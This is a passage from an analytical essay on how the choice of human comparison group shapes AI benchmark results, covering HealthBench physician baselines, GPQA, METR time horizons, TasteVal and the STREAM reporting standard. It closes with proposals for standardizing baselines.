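| Physicians with replies from September 2024 models (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 31% |
| Physicians with replies from April 2025 models (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 48% |
| The April 2025 models alone | 49% |

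The physicians improved the replies of the 2024 models but not those of the 2025 models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* also reports. A 2025 model could score higher than the 49%, since o3 alone scored 60% on the full benchmark.

"Physician performance" means something different in each of the first three rows. The score reflects what physicians know and choose to write down when they write alone, but when they start from a model's reply, it mostly reflects the quality of that reply and whether their edits improve or worsen it. A physician who changed nothing in the 2025 replies would score about 49%, so the 48% average could come from physicians who changed little or from good and bad edits that cancelled out. Counting the criteria that each edit gained or lost would show which.

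Physicians' responses outperformed those of the 2024 models only when the physicians had the models' replies in front of them. Physicians writing alone had the lowest score of all. Digital Health Insights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) omitted this distinction when it reported that physician-written responses outperformed those of the 2024 models.

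### Low effort and unfamiliar scoring rules

A physician could score 13% because they didn't try, or because they worked hard on the kind of reply that works in a clinic. More pay or time might lead physicians to try harder, but a conscientious doctor may still leave out things they weren't told would earn points.

OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers to medical questions. The Decoder adds that this format may suit AI better than physicians. A doctor in a consultation can say two sentences and wait for the next question, but a HealthBench answer has to cover everything in one reply.

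The score of GPT-3.5, an old model, suggests that the format matters a great deal. Inspect Evals gives OpenAI's original result for it as 16%, slightly above physicians writing without AI. Few people would conclude that GPT-3.5 knew more medicine than the physicians, but it did write chatbot replies by default.

Training experiments also suggest that HealthBench measures more than medical knowledge. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, describes a model trained partly on simulated consultations and scoring criteria like HealthBench's. The model's score on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations rose from 24% to 51%, but its results on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed about the same or improved slightly. The report also cites ConRub-Med, a project whose training raised a model's score on the same conversations from 9% to 33% while its score on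 a difficult medical exam fell from 22% to 18%.

These models learned what a high-scoring reply looks like, and physicians could presumably learn it too. Seeing a model's reply may have taught them some of this, which would help explain the rise from 13% to 31%. But the reply also supplied medical facts and saved them typing, so the rise doesn't show whether physicians scored lower without it because they didn't know what a high-scoring reply looks like, lacked medical knowledge, or made little effort.

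A better experiment would show one group of physicians good replies to other conversations before they wrote their own, to teach them the format without giving them any answers. A second group could get no examples but earn a bonus for high scores. If only the examples raised scores, unfamiliarity with the format would be the more likely explanation. If only the bonus did, the original physicians had probably not been trying very hard.

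### Do longer answers score higher?

Longer replies have more chances to meet criteria. Inspect Evals reports that 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern communication quality, so a writer usually has more to gain from adding a relevant warning than to lose from being wordy. But a longer reply also has more room for mistakes, and about 30% of the criteria carry negative points.

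A text can be fairly accurate and still score badly because it leaves things out. Agnoli and colleagues put HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries averaged 283 words and earned 54% of the points for accuracy, 22% of those for completeness, and 38% overall. Their overall score was almost three times the physicians' 13%, even though they weren't written as chatbot replies either, so an unfamiliar format may not fully explain the physicians' low score. However, Agnoli and colleagues used only English questions about health problems, which may have been easier than the full set.

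Comparing longer and shorter answers from the same model shows the effect of length more directly. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions from a different benchmark. The detailed answers were three to four times as long as the concise ones, and both models' scores rose with length.

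In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), an answer's score depended on how many criteria it covered, not on length itself. The paper compared answers from two models, one of which wrote more than twice as much as the other. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but the two models' average scores were almost identical (0.875 for the brief one and 0.868 for the wordy one) because the brief model covered as many criteria in fewer words. A physician could in principle do the same, but would have to guess which points the criteria included.

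### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians instead of the public. Its 525 tasks cover consultations, medical writing and research. OpenAI selected them from 15,079 candidate conversations. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that 190 physicians contributed.

OpenAI had a physician in the matching specialty write the baseline reply for each task. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that these physicians had unlimited time and internet access. Those conditions were much better than in Microsoft's first diagnosis study, where physicians could not look anything up. OpenAI's physicians scored 43.7%.

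The physicians were allowed unlimited time but may not have used much of it. Internet access may also have reintroduced some AI help. When Agnoli and colleagues searched for HealthBench questions in September 2026, Google showed an AI Overview for 96% of them. A physician who looked up a similar question would probably have seen one too, unless told to avoid AI Overviews.

The table combines OpenAI's scores from the launch with two that the KMed report gives for newer models in November 2026.

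| Who wrote the replies | Score | Points above or below physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.1% | +15.4 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | +15.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.8% | +14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1% | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0% | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7% | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1% | −7.6 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search medical literature, beat the physicians by 15 points at launch, but GPT-5.4 without that workspace led by only 4.4. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, estimate the standard error of their own system's score on the 525 tasks at 2.3 points. If the scores of GPT-5.4 and the physicians are about as uncertain, a 4.4-point lead is roughly 1.3 standard errors of the difference between two scores, which chance could easily produce. The 15-point lead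 is more than four standard errors. By November, general-purpose models also led by about 15 points.

The choice of grader can also shift scores by several points. MDIA, a system made by Cruz and Rey-Blanco's employer, TietAI, scored 62.7% when GPT-5.4 graded its replies and 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. MDIA itself runs on Google's Gemini models. Changing the grader would probably not erase a 15-point lead, but the smaller lead is less secure, especially since OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade GPT-5.4's own replies.

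Another difference could have lowered the models' scores. In 115 of the tasks, the clinician's last message follows up on earlier ones, for example by requesting a table of the foods allowed on a diet already mentioned. A widely used testing program sends the model only that last message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored about six points higher when it was given the whole conversation, but they could not find out which method OpenAI had used. If OpenAI's models received only the last message while the physicians read everything, the models' true lead would be larger.

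### A penalty for long replies

OpenAI adjusted the Professional scores for length. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, a reply loses 0.00294 percentage points for each character beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 5.9 points. If the penalty is about the right size, the models could no longer outscore the physicians simply by writing more.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results give a rough check. They shortened their system's replies from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, which reduced penalties by about 4.7 points. But the score rose by only 1.1 points, so the shorter replies must have lost about 3.6 points by meeting fewer criteria. For this system, the penalties for the longer replies slightly outweighed the points gained by meeting more criteria.

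The length adjustment may not be right for every reply. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the extra characters could be references or patient-specific warnings, which a clinician would want to keep. In their data, replies under 2,000 characters scored lowest, averaging 47%, compared with 68% for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The short replies may have answered different kinds of questions, but the gap suggests that a physician who wrote very briefly could still have been at a disadvantage after the adjustment.

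### Why physicians scored 13% on one test and 44% on the other

Physicians scored about 31 points higher on HealthBench Professional than on the original HealthBench. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on the new test, 21 points lower than the 67.2% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5's reasoning version on the original. The changes between the two tests raised the physicians' scores but lowered the model's, so the new test isn't simply easier.

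Some of the changes, such as the length penalty, would mainly lower models' scores. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, and about a third of the tasks come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses. A question that a chatbot answers badly isn't necessarily hard for a specialist.

Other changes would mainly help physicians. Time, internet access and the right specialty should all improve a reply, though how much they contributed depends on how much the 2025 writers lacked them. The readers also changed, and physicians regularly write notes and advice for colleagues, who don't need a full explanation or a reminder to see a doctor.

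The list of criteria is also much shorter. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, count 1,135 criteria for the 525 tasks, or about two per task, compared with a median of 11 in the original. A brief expert reply can get full marks if the criteria cover only the one or two points that matter most, but it might miss most of a list of 11.

This advantage is smaller than the count suggests, because some criteria combine several requirements. A reply that covers three of four points earns nothing on a criterion that requires "all of the following", while a single point earns full marks on one that requires "at least one of the following". When Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate items, the scores of six models fell by up to three points, but their order stayed the same. They did not regrade the physicians' replies. If physicians tend to make one good point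 and stop, splitting the "at least one" criteria would lower their scores more than the models'.

Physicians may also have lost points for reasons they couldn't have foreseen. Dixit and Hosseini had five AI models look for flaws in the grading criteria, and a majority of the models judged 56% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, for example by demanding something the clinician hadn't asked for. The models often disagreed about which criteria were flawed, so the figure is rough. A model trained on similar criteria might learn to include such extras, which a physician who simply answered the question would leave out.

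OpenAI changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from the two baselines which change mattered most. To find out, OpenAI could ask the physicians from the second study to answer a few hundred of the original conversations with the same time and internet access they had in that study. If they still scored close to 13%, the tasks and scoring would explain most of the difference, and better working conditions would explain little of it.

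## Expert baselines in science, software and research benchmarks

Like HealthBench Professional, many science and software benchmarks compare AI with experts, but their designers disagree about who counts as an expert and how to turn experts' work into a baseline. The baseline may be the experts' average score, the time that successful experts took or the best expert's result, and the same model can look better or worse depending on which is used.

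### GPQA's specialists and non-specialists

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. The non-experts were highly skilled people from other fields, such as a physicist answering a question about organic chemistry. They could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they answered only 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so web access can't have helped them much.

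Rein and colleagues also report a higher expert score, 74%, which discounts clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. This adjusted score is reasonable for showing that the questions have answers a specialist would accept. It is less suitable as a standard for AI, because models' scores are not corrected for careless mistakes in the same way. The experts' raw score is the fairer comparison, and a model that scored 70% would exceed it but fall below the adjusted score.

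The best GPT-4 set-up scored 39% on GPQA in 2023. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said GPQA was approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score so highly that the test is hardly useful for comparing them. Leading models have long since passed both expert figures, so GPQA's human baseline is now mainly of historical interest.

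### How METR turns human time into difficulty

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do.

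To calculate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For two times, this is the square root of their product, so 40 and 90 minutes give 60.) The model then attempts each task about eight times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and β measures how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is 0 and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

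Suppose a model attempts three tasks, and two groups of people provide the human completion times. One group takes three times as long as the other on every task.

| Task | Model's success rate | Faster group | Slower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| B | 50% | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |
| C | 20% | 240 minutes | 720 minutes |

The curve fits both sets of times exactly, with β = 1 and natural logarithms. The same model answers give a horizon of one hour if METR uses the faster group's times and three hours if it uses the slower group's.

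If one human comparison group is slower than another by the same factor on every task, using the slower group raises all models' time horizons by that factor and leaves the apparent rate of progress unchanged. If the factor varies between tasks, the apparent rate can change too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes estimated at one to four hours took contractors between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

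The estimates therefore made easy tasks look shorter than they were for the contractors, which mostly lowered the horizons of weaker models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while the stronger o1 had 51 and 39 minutes. Horizons appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the time estimates may explain this difference, but contractors tested only six tasks, which is too few to confirm it.

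Even measured human completion times don't track difficulty for AI evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. One reason may be that people spend much of a short task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that these activities took between a quarter and three-quarters of people's time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

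### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they were new to each task. To see how much that mattered, Kwa and colleagues used real problems from one of METR's code repositories to compare contractors with the *maintainers*, the staff who looked after the code.

On the four problems with recorded times for both groups, the maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93. The contractors were roughly 5 to 18 times slower. The actual gap on the second problem was wider, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before it was usable.

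The contractors often didn't know the tools, and asked themselves questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data). The AI models knew the tools but struggled with the wider codebase. One problem required only simple comments in ten files, which a maintainer added in five minutes, but no model succeeded in 30 attempts. Overall, the models' results were consistent with what the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

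On these four problems, the contractors took about 12 times as long on average (using the geometric mean). If the same ratio applied to all of METR's tasks, a two-hour horizon would shrink to about ten minutes. It probably doesn't, because METR designs most of its tasks to need little background knowledge. The comparison also covers only four problems. But it supports the advice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to read a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues think the contractors were much better than the average software engineer, which may partly offset their unfamiliarity with the tasks.

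Maintainers are also demanding judges. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by people. Their projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them this time. METR therefore reports AI results as a share of that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Without this baseline, readers might have assumed that good human work would get 100%.

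### What happens to failed human attempts

In the 2025 paper, 286 of the 558 human attempts on METR's longer tasks succeeded. METR calculates task times from successful attempts only. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more.

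Leaving out people's failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after five, METR records it as a two-hour task, so a model that can do it probably gets too little credit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and recent progress look too slow.

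METR also measured the contractors as it measures models, by counting their failures. Their time horizon was about 90 minutes, slightly below the 110 minutes of OpenAI's o3 model, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the contractors' figure artificially low, and they warn against comparing it directly with a model's.

The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much a model's estimated time horizon can depend on the human baseline. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's contractors as the baseline, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon comes out at 444 billion minutes. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks, it would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for reaching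 human level would move much less, from early to late 2026. The 444 billion figure is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the method when the human curve comes from people with an incentive to give up.

### Tasks too long to time

Human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer, and measuring the newest models requires the longest tasks. In the original set, METR had human times for 148 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for 21. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, adds that long tasks are scarce and that their human times are more often guesses. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours with that set of tasks unreliable.

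METR updated the measure in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks with much longer estimated human times. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). An expert's estimate of how long a week-long task takes could easily be off by a factor of two. If the estimates for the other long tasks had similar errors, the horizon would be off by about the same factor.

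The update also included work for which time is a poor measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### People with AI help

METR banned AI tools for most of its timed tasks but allowed them for RE-Bench, a group of seven machine-learning tasks. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each. METR counts each as an eight-hour task, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. AI help would raise the score the model has to match. *WeirdML time horizons* points out that AI help would shorten the recorded time on tasks where METR measures time instead. Both effects lower the model's time horizon.

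It also matters which AI people use. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help them speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A baseline that allows "AI tools" without naming them could therefore shift by a factor of 1.8 within a year or so.

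### TasteVal's strengthened baseline

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to give human experts better conditions. The benchmark tests how well a person or model chooses experiments and interprets the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. The person or model only describes each experiment. A separate AI agent, which runs Claude Opus 4.8 for people and models alike, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back, so a good researcher doesn't lose points for slow programming.

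The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks, and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

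The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, whereas the physicians in Microsoft's first diagnosis study spent about seven hours each on all their cases. The experts still had to learn how to use the system, which often rejected their descriptions as too vague. Rejections per proposed experiment fell by 69% from the first ten hours of computing to the last ten. The rejections probably did little harm, because a rejected experiment used no computing time.

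Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the human standard takes 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The *performance multiplier* compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the human standard gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
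| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose compute multiplier is significantly above 1. It needed less than half the compute, but its final results were only 14% better. The figures for the newest models are partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared those models with Opus 5.0 and then converted the results into human terms using other models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and humans.

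The strongest human researchers were better than Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from noise. They first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models on four tasks without telling them how the scoring worked, which is closer to real research. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts knew the scoring when they set the baseline, so we can't conclude from the lower figure that Opus 5.0 would do worse than people who didn't know it either.

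### The best of two or more attempts

Using the best of several attempts as the human baseline raises it even if nobody's skill improves. Suppose an expert is equally likely to score 40, 60 or 80 on a task, for an average of 60. With two such experts, the chance that at least one scores 80 is 5 in 9, and the better score averages about 69.

| Number of attempts | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
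| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 6 | 78 |

A model that always scored 65 would beat the typical expert but score below the average best of two. The effect of choosing the best score depends on how much experts differ, and there would be none if they all scored 60. Jaffe and Sherburn report large differences among their experts, so choosing the best attempts probably raised the baseline considerably.

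The models made six runs per task, compared with an average of three human attempts. But a model's result is the average of its runs, while the human result is the best attempt. In the invented example, a model exactly as good as a typical expert would average 60 against a human standard of 73, and appear 18% worse. The two would tie if the model's best of three runs counted, and the model would lead with 78 if its best of six did.

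The human standard for the compute multiplier is even stronger than the best single attempt. At each score, Jaffe and Sherburn use the least compute any expert needed to reach it. If one expert makes quick early progress and then stalls, while another starts slowly and finishes higher, the standard combines the first expert's start with the second's finish.

In a separate analysis, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models up to three attempts at six of the tasks and kept the one with the best validation score, which the model can see while it works. Selecting attempts this way is more realistic than selecting the human results by their final test scores, which nobody can see in advance. Extra model attempts are also cheap, since a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Six runs would therefore cost less than a fifth as much as one human attempt.

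The main comparison therefore puts the models at a disadvantage, which makes Opus 5.5's win more convincing. For the same reason, a multiplier below 1 doesn't show that a model is worse than a typical expert. Opus 4.8, at 0.84, may well be better.

Barring the experts from using AI favoured the models, since many researchers now use AI to plan experiments and interpret results. The ban was necessary if the aim was to measure human research taste. But an AI laboratory deciding whether to hand this work to a model would want to know whether Opus 5.5 does better alone than with one of these experts, and the study did not test experts working with the model.

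## What the cases share and how baselines can be standardized

TasteVal's experts spent a median of 67 hours on one task, while the physicians in Microsoft's first diagnosis study spent about 12 minutes on each case. Researchers used both groups to represent human performance.

The table compares ten cases. "Measured" means that researchers compared results from two groups or under two sets of conditions. "Inferred" means that they or their critics judged from other evidence how the human comparison group affected the result. A dash marks a property with no clear bearing on the result.

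| Case and comparison group | Conformity | Expertise | Effort | Resources | How the result moved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972: three paranoid patients | Judges expected odd replies | – | Only patients willing to take part | – | Judges excused strange replies, which helped the machine | Inferred |
| First Loebner contest: two members of the public | – | One knew Shakespeare very well | – | – | Her knowledge made her look like a machine | Inferred from judges' reasons |
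| Three-party Turing test: students and online workers | Students shared a campus and were close in age | – | No known bonus for convincing the judge | – | LLaMa won 65% of games with online workers, 45% with students | Gap measured, cause inferred |
| Finnish Turing test: 36 Finns | Wrote less casually than judges expected | – | Gift-card raffle | – | Judges took casual writing for human, which helped the machine | Inferred |
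| Microsoft translation: two agencies | – | Professional translators | One agency edited heavily for style | – | Human lead in accuracy was 15 points with one agency, 9 with the other | Measured, but the gap is small |
| Microsoft diagnosis: physicians | – | Generalists | About 12 minutes per case in the first study | None, or textbooks and search | References raised the human score from 22% to 36% | Measured |
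| HealthBench: physicians | – | New to chatbot-style replies | Unclear | None, or an AI draft | Drafts from 2025 models raised the human score from 13% to 48% | Measured |
| METR: contractors and maintainers | – | Contractors were new to the code | Pay encouraged giving up on hard tasks | Mostly no AI | Contractors took 12 times as long, which makes AI look better | Measured on four problems |
| TasteVal: 24 researchers | Results varied widely | Experience in the exact field | Median of 67 hours | No AI for planning or interpretation | Using only the best attempts raised the human standard | Inferred |
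| HumanVQA: 100 online participants | Agreement rose with accuracy | – | 84 passed every attention check | A glimpse, or unlimited viewing | Better conditions raised the human score from 67% to 81% | Measured |

### Exams and Turing tests

When researchers score people against an answer key, more expertise and better resources should raise the human baseline. In the measured cases, they raised it by about 14 points, both for Microsoft's physicians and for the participants in HumanVQA.

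A Turing test has no such rule, because a witness succeeds by matching the interrogator's idea of a person. Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare would have earned her high marks in an exam, but it led at least one Loebner judge to call her a computer. A careless witness probably helps the machine, but a careful one can too. At Bletchley Park, a witness who seems to have withheld a name to obey the rules convinced a judge that no person was there.

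When people behave uniformly, a machine can be harder or easier to identify, as the example of scripted replies in the first section showed. Experimental evidence for this is limited, because none of the Turing tests in the table varied how uniformly people behaved while keeping the machine the same.

In an exam, conformity partly results from doing well, because people who answer correctly also agree with one another. When Kang and colleagues showed an image for 80 milliseconds and asked the question afterwards, participants were unanimous on only 21.6% of the items, compared with 44.8% in the most favourable condition.

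### What published baselines leave out

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing human baselines lack the rigor and documentation to support many claims of "super-human" performance. They turned their framework for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines into a checklist, and used it to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI systems.

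Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list some common faults that such reviews have found: samples that are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models tested on different questions, and no measure of uncertainty. Testing people and models on different questions doesn't always distort the result. Microsoft's system did about as well on the 56 cases given to physicians as on the full set, but readers could check this only because the researchers reported both figures.

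Kang and colleagues counted how often such details are missing in one field. They read the 101 papers behind a widely used collection of image-question benchmarks:

- 52 had no human baseline.
- 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, which leaves 21 that gave both.
- One stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution.

The researchers stress that this is a gap in documentation and doesn't show that the studies were careless. Some of the published scores were only meant to show that people could do the task. It becomes a problem when someone later uses such a score to claim that a model has surpassed people. Of the 47 papers that reported human accuracy, 40 put it above 70%, but readers usually can't tell what participants were allowed to do to reach that level.

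Incentives vary too. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of research on how people make decisions with AI, found 88 papers that described participants' pay. In 47, participants received base pay and could earn a bonus. The other 41 mentioned only base pay, so participants may have earned the same whether they tried or not.

When judges compare two pieces of work, a small sample can also hide a real difference in quality. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed large collections of human preferences between AI outputs and concluded that inconclusive results often come from too few judgments, not from equally good models. A tie between a person and a machine can have the same cause, as Microsoft's 2018 translation test showed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, accordingly recommends in its *Best Practice*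 guidance for outside evaluators that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust".

### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. For each human baseline, a developer must at minimum report:

- how many people took part and their qualifications, including the exact field of anyone called an expert
- summary statistics for their performance
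- how much time they had
- what resources they could use, such as internet access or specialist software.

For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated the participants, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain their score is, and how their test differed from the AI's. It must report any signs of poor motivation. A developer without a human baseline must explain why it has none and offer another way to interpret the AI's score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

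The standard asks about motivation because a "poorly elicited human sample" can produce an artificially low baseline and lead a developer to overstate the model's risk. In its hypothetical example, fifteen experts average 62% on one test and the model averages 47.3%. One of the example's warning signs is a model that scores above the expert average on at least two tests. If the experts had been bored and averaged 45%, this test would have counted towards the warning even though the model had not changed. In an advertisement for a medical or accounting product, the same mistake would overstate the system's usefulness.

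The invented experts receive $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 for a high score. The largest bonus is an eighth of the $1,600 they could earn without it. Fourteen of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher, but people paid to try hard have a reason to say they did. The time they spent on each question is probably better evidence of effort.

STREAM governs only what developers report. A developer could comply in full by stating that its experts had ten minutes, no tools and no incentive to do well. Readers would then know that the baseline was weak, but not what result a stronger one would have produced.

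### Typical workers, the best experts and experts with their usual tools

Researchers who disagree about the right comparison group are often asking different questions.

An employer who wonders whether AI could replace staff in a particular job needs to know how the typical worker in that job performs. The representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues recommend would help little, since most adults can't do the job at all. It suits their question of how a system compares with people in general.

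*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, compared AI with typical workers. Twelve licensed accountants worked through four month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right figures and calculating its results for the month. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes.

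Even here, it isn't obvious who counts as typical. Barton calls the participants junior accountants, although they averaged about five and a half years' experience. The task writers had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The participants' 37% is therefore a little better than expected for juniors but would be poor for mid-level staff, though Opus 5 outscored them whichever label applies.

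The best expert is the right standard for frontier capability, meaning whether AI can do something that no person can. Jaffe and Sherburn applied this standard by keeping only the best human attempt at each TasteVal task. The result then depends on how many people try and whether one person has to solve every task.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that produced two different baselines from the same answers. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, while the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, solved 22%, which beat the average team by less than one problem but fell below the combined score.

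Neither figure is ideal. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, so 19% is probably too low for a fully qualified team. With the 35% figure, people get eight attempts at each problem and the model gets only one. Epoch AI settled on a range of about 20–30% for these problems.

Counting a puzzle as solved if anyone in a group solves it can make human performance look almost perfect. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set of ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. Ten workers tried each puzzle, and 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. If every worker had an independent 64% chance of solving each puzzle, at least one of the ten would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The 99% is therefore evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but not that any one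 person could solve nearly all of them.

To find out whether AI would help in practice, researchers need to compare it with experts who have their usual tools. A hospital that already has textbooks and search can't judge a system's benefit from a comparison with doctors who have neither, so the relevant score for Microsoft's physicians is 36%, not 22%.

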